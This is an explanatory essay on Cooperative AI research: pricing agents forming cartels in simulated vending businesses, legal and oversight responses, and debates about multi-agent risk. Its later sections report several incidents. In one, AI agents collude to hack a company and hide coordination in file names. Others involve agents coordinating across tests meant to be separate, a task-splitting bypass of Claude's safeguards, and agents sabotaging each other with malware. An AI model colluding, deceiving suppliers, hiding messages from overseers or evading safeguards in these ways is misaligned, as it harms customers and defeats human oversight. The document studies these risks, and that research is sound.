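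The pricing agents in these experiments could not talk to each other. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer openly formed cartels, using an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, though they were instructed only to maximise profit.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, has models run competing vending machines and lets them email one another. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five such games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered proposing it anyway.

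Some newer models have not colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. The samples are small, and Fable 5 sometimes remarked that its customers were simulated, so the rates may not match what the models would do in a real shop. But Opus 5.5 evidently understood how to collude and declined to, so a model can have a low propensity to collude without being ignorant of how to do it.

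### Would better cooperation make collusion worse?

Calvano's pricing programs were trained only to maximize profit, not to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices high. That work came before the Cooperative AI agenda, and Dafoe and colleagues cited it as a warning. The experiments therefore show that the harm is real, but not that Cooperative AI research causes it.

Better tools for cooperation could make collusion more stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. According to Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch's account, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

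Sol could cheat because the others could not enforce their agreement. A binding contract would have kept all three prices at $2.15 or more, and the Cooperative AI agenda aims to give agents that kind of tool. Multilateral contracts looked like a promising protection against coercion, but they don't protect against collusion, because the customers are not parties to them.

Whether cooperation does harm also depends on what researchers reward. Suppose they train two selling agents to maximise their joint payoff in a simulation without customers. The joint payoff is highest, at 16, when the price is 6, so successful training produces a cartel. If the researchers also count consumer surplus, the best price is 2 and the total is 32. The Cooperative AI Foundation defines cooperative intelligence in terms of social welfare, which ought to include the customers, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and many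 similar games include only the players.

None of the pricing experiments compared agents that had learned to cooperate with agents that hadn't, so they can't measure how much Cooperative AI research adds to collusion. Two sellers that see each other's prices every day can often collude already, so better tools for cooperation would probably add little. Cartels tend to break down in markets with many sellers, secret prices or rare large contracts, because members can profit by cheating. Binding commitments between AI agents could do much more damage in those markets by preventing the cheating.

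### Restricting harmful cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues left open the question of when society should restrict cooperation. They hoped that economists and governance specialists would help develop a general theory.

Existing law deals with agreements between sellers more easily than with high prices that machines reach independently. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents and would train its models only on data at least a year old. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that pools data from several owners to recommend rents. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm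 as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. These rules leave a gap where two sellers' AI agents arrive at high prices without an agreement or an exchange of private data. But in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

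Idowu and colleagues have examined how other human defences against cartels might work for AI agents. One is leniency for the first member to confess, which deliberately puts cartel members in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A platform for AI agents could similarly spare the first agent that reports a secret agreement.

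Another defence is to limit what competitors can learn about one another. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing price increases that they were considering but had not committed to. A similar limit on AI agents would conflict with the agenda's aim of helping them understand one another.

Regulators could also punish the agents directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between Q-learning programs. Outside a simulation, a developer might escape a penalty by slightly changing its agent and releasing it under a new name. Severe penalties could also discourage useful cooperation, since nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish it from collusion.

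Detecting collusion means examining the whole group of agents. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether groups of agents would commit fraud together, but gave no overall risk rating for collusion because a model's abilities alone don't determine this risk. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used nineteen models to audit groups of agents that were supposed to work towards a shared goal. It compared the agents' messages to each other with the harm their actions did to the group's results. Agents often planned to collude but didn't, so an auditor who read only their messages would overestimate the damage. Researchers also worry that AI systems could collude against the people overseeing them.

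Oversight may need to differ from model to model. Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* tested three kinds on pairs of pricing agents: keeping a log, asking the agent once to revise its decision, and vetoing the decision. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while a request to revise worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three.

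## Does the research prepare for a world of many AI systems, or hasten it?

Cartels of pricing agents are an early example of what can go wrong when AI systems with different owners deal with each other. The Cooperative AI agenda is meant to prepare for a world where such dealings are common. Its critics worry that the research will also bring that world closer.

### How one powerful system becomes many

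In May 2020, about half a year before the Cooperative AI paper, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal published the fullest case for preparing early. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they asked how AI could lead to human extinction and examined 29 research directions that might help prevent it.

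ARCHES classifies the ways people delegate tasks to AI systems by how many people and how many systems are involved. An institution counts as one person if it is organised well enough to act like one. If a delivery company uses one agent to schedule its vans, that is single/single delegation, and if it uses several agents, that is single/multi. If two companies share one agent to allocate a loading bay, that is multi/single, and if each company has its own agent, that is multi/multi.

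Most safety research up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argued that this case would not last. Their multiplicity thesis was that once someone could delegate effectively to a powerful system, there would soon be many stakeholders and many systems. Outsiders would want a share in controlling the system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that saw what it could do would try to build their own.

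A catastrophe could then happen even if no single team had built a dangerous system. In one of the report's examples, group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks a key ability. Around the same time, group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. A's system finds and uses the algorithm, and nobody can stop what follows. Neither group built the resulting system alone, so neither had checked whether it was safe.

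Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would cope with such a world. As grounds for hope, they noted that governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. As grounds for worry, they noted that competing trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices fell suddenly, and that commanders in the First World War had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun. They therefore offered a value judgement instead of a forecast, saying that it is wise to study the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions.

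This strongly supports the Cooperative AI agenda's choice of subject. It supports any particular project more weakly, because ARCHES does not rank its 29 research directions and discusses the possible harmful side effects of each. Critch and Krueger write that if they had excluded research that might do harm, "the result would have been a very empty document".

### A low score for multi-agent learning

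Six months later, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He rated how much each would help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and how neglected it was or would become. He called the scores entirely subjective. Five of the ten areas appear here.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
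|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method that the *Nature* comment favoured, a score of 2 because he expected it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Scale was part of his worry about AI in general. If AI systems carry out an operation a million times, and failures are independent, each operation must be about 99.99994 per cent safe to give even a 55 per cent chance of no failures.

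He thought the most promising work in the field was on cooperation between competing agents that different parties had trained separately. It could prevent conflicts between fleets of machines in which people would be collateral damage. But he feared it could also help machines cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans". People might gradually lose influence, and machines that cooperated better and faster might replace them entirely.

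Critch was scoring a whole field, a month before Dafoe, Graepel and their colleagues published their agenda. He gave an even lower score to preference learning, in which AI systems learn what people want, although many alignment researchers regarded it as central to their work.

Critch's rating of 7 for computational social choice, the design of algorithms for group decisions, supports another part of the agenda. He expected that AI systems would act too quickly for people to monitor and that society would need other algorithms to hold them to account. He also argued that governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible, so researchers can make a regulation politically feasible by showing that companies could comply with it. On this view, the agenda's work on institutions is worth much more than its work on the skills of individual agents.

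Multi-agent reinforcement learning and social choice are hard to separate, however. Sammy Martin, who later spoke at the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar on differential progress, asked in the comments about research that looks for a voting rule under which learning agents will cooperate. Such research belongs to both fields, so it could receive either field's score.

### Earlier deployment or safer deployment?

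Critch gave preference learning a low score because he thought progress in alignment leads companies to release powerful AI systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. The same argument could apply to cooperation, since a company will be more willing to release an agent that works well with other companies' agents.

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the assumption behind this argument. Suppose a company's agents start at zero and gain one point of reliability and one point of speed each year, and new research raises the yearly gain in reliability to 1.5 points. If the company releases its agents as soon as reliability reaches 5, which is roughly how Critch saw it, the research shortens the wait from five years to three years and four months, and the agents are no more reliable at release. Christiano thought companies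 would weigh several qualities together. If the company instead waits until reliability and speed add up to 10, the research shortens the wait only to four years, and the agents have a reliability of 6 at release instead of 5.

Critch replied that decisions about deployment depend mainly on reliability. If he is right, cooperation research speeds up deployment to the extent that it fixes failures that would stop a company from releasing its agents. A seller would hold back an agent that kept losing deals, so fixing that fault speeds up deployment. The seller has much less reason to hold back an agent that overcharges customers by colluding, so research on preventing collusion should have little effect on when agents are deployed.

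Christiano also doubted that a world of many aligned systems needed a new technical field. In his view, firms and governments could use aligned AI as they use staff, and AI systems that represented individual people could take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving institutions was very important, but did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also supported making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society, which is close to the agenda's plan for tools that help people cooperate. On first impression, he would not have ranked social choice so far above multi-agent learning.

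Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everybody's power to act does not make society healthier and may speed it towards a destructive outcome. He argued that an AI system also has to fit into society, which requires it to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than its user. He had come to think that problems of this kind were more likely to cause extinction than any other single source, including systems that disobey their users.

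Rohin Shah, who later reviewed the *Nature* comment, replied that alignment research would be useful even for Critch's own purposes, because regulators will usually ask for something vague, such as fairness. Developers then have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does in new situations. These tasks fall largely within the fields that Critch had scored lowest. Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about which risks were greatest, and he was more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope.

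Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that the value of cooperative skill depends on alignment. If developers fail to align individual systems, it may be better if those systems coordinate badly. This is a serious problem for the agenda, because its researchers have no control over how quickly alignment advances.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

Krueger returned to the fear of human exclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and three others. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the institutions lose much of their reason to look after human interests. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

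The loading bay example shows how better cooperation could contribute. As long as the two companies' agents keep jamming the bay, each company needs a dispatcher who can phone the other to clear it. If the agents learn to cooperate, each company earns 3 and neither needs a dispatcher. This counts as a complete success in the payoff table, because the table doesn't measure whether people still take part in the decision.

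But competition is the main cause in Krueger's argument. A company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hand more control to AI even if they would all prefer to stop. The agenda's work on commitments and institutions could help people solve this cooperation problem. Cooperation between people may be the only way to preserve human involvement, which cooperation between machines makes less necessary. The agenda promotes both kinds of cooperation, and its central concept of joint welfare does not distinguish between them.

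### Would the skills arrive anyway?

*Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, written by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, argued that other people were already developing the dangerous skills. Critch's forecast supports this, since he expected multi-agent learning not to be neglected at all by 2030. But seven of the eight people who wrote the 2020 agenda worked at DeepMind, which builds AI agents, so those who would develop the skills anyway include their own colleagues. And if AI systems would learn to cooperate without the research, many of the benefits its supporters promise would also come without it.

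In 2017 Graepel, Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind ran an early experiment on what happens when learning agents become more capable. They trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. In the first, the agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent from the game. They fired more often when apples were scarce, and agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. In the second game, two wolves hunted prey and received a larger reward if both were close by at the capture. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game. Greater capability helped the agents learn whichever strategy was more complicated, which was aggression in the first game and cooperation in the second.

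Language models have since given a similarly mixed answer. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games. They told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They then added mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

- In repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
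- In reputation, players changed partners each round but could see how their new partner had behaved.
- In mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knew in advance.
- In contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 per cent means that everyone defected and 100 per cent that everyone cooperated. The last column is for a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

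| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, with partner's own history | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Two 2025 papers, one by Li and Shirado and the other by a team including David Guzman Piedrahita, who also co-wrote *CoopEval*, had found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than other models. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without such reasoning also defect.

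That doesn't show that newer models are worse at cooperating. A player told to maximise its own points should defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. When contracts or mediators made cooperation profitable, the newer models generally used them well, and GPT-4o earned the least. General progress seems to have given models much of the skill needed to make deals, contrary to the forecast in *Nature*, but it hasn't made them inclined to cooperate when they have nothing to gain. Somebody still has to supply the contracts, mediators and courts, which fits Critch's preference for work on institutions.

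The poor result for reputation matters most for open markets, where an agent may never meet the same partner twice. In theory, reputation can support full cooperation if agents are likely enough to keep playing. In the experiment, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Commercial training has apparently not solved this problem, so it would be a good target for a field that wants to change what would otherwise happen.

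Even supporters of cooperative AI research have warned that it could speed up AI in general. In a 2022 list of research problems that might reduce existential risk, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave cooperative AI the top rating for importance and neglectedness, but the lowest for tractability. They warned that some approaches would just make agents better at playing games, and suggested giving agents a disposition to cooperate instead. To avoid encouraging collusion, they favoured traits such as helping strangers, because cartels exclude strangers. They also hoped that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that sought power, as long as the group was stronger than the individual.

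### From promoting cooperation to studying its failures

The Cooperative AI Foundation has increasingly focused on the dangers of interacting agents. In February 2025 it published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson co-wrote both this report and the 2020 agenda, while Dafoe and Graepel co-wrote only the agenda. The report sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, so too much cooperation now counts as a failure, as well as too little. The foundation's announcement, *New Report* (2025), called for safety research to extend beyond single systems.

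Some of these failures have since happened. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reviewed three cases for the foundation. In one, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

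In another case, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests that were supposed to be separate. In the third, a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to different Claude agents.

The OpenAI case is limited evidence about ordinary use, because the company had turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models that refused fewer requests. But it is directly relevant to the claim that agents will learn these skills anyway. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that one important cause of the harmful cooperation was training agents to work under another agent's direction, which made them more willing to defer to their peers. Companies train agents this way so that groups of them can take on larger tasks. The harmful cooperation therefore seems to have come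 from commercial training, and there is no sign that the Cooperative AI agenda contributed.

The case also counts against the hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. However, the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join in. Such shared causes complicate Critch's calculation about a million operations, which treated failures as independent. If one message can lead many agents to misbehave together, failures may be rarer than the calculation implies, but each could be much larger.

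Teaching agents to be less cooperative has its own dangers. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents. When Claude lied and formed cartels in a business simulation, Anthropic partly blamed that training. In another Anthropic experiment, agents given conflicting instructions for the same software project sabotaged each other with self-replicating malware. Anderson concludes that developers are far from knowing how to avoid conflict and collusion at the same time.

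The June 2026 funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA reflects this change of emphasis. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) asks for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor and control large groups of agents, none of which is for making agents better at cooperating. The call names Critch and Krueger's report among its forerunners, alongside the 2020 agenda. It offers grants of up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones.

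Some of the work could still hasten deployment. A company could use a realistic simulated marketplace to train agents as well as to find their faults. One of the three papers that inspired the call, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, supports infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure contracts at scale without intermediaries. Contracts were the most effective mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, so this infrastructure could prevent many failures of cooperation. It would also remove one of the main practical obstacles to letting agents do business with strangers.
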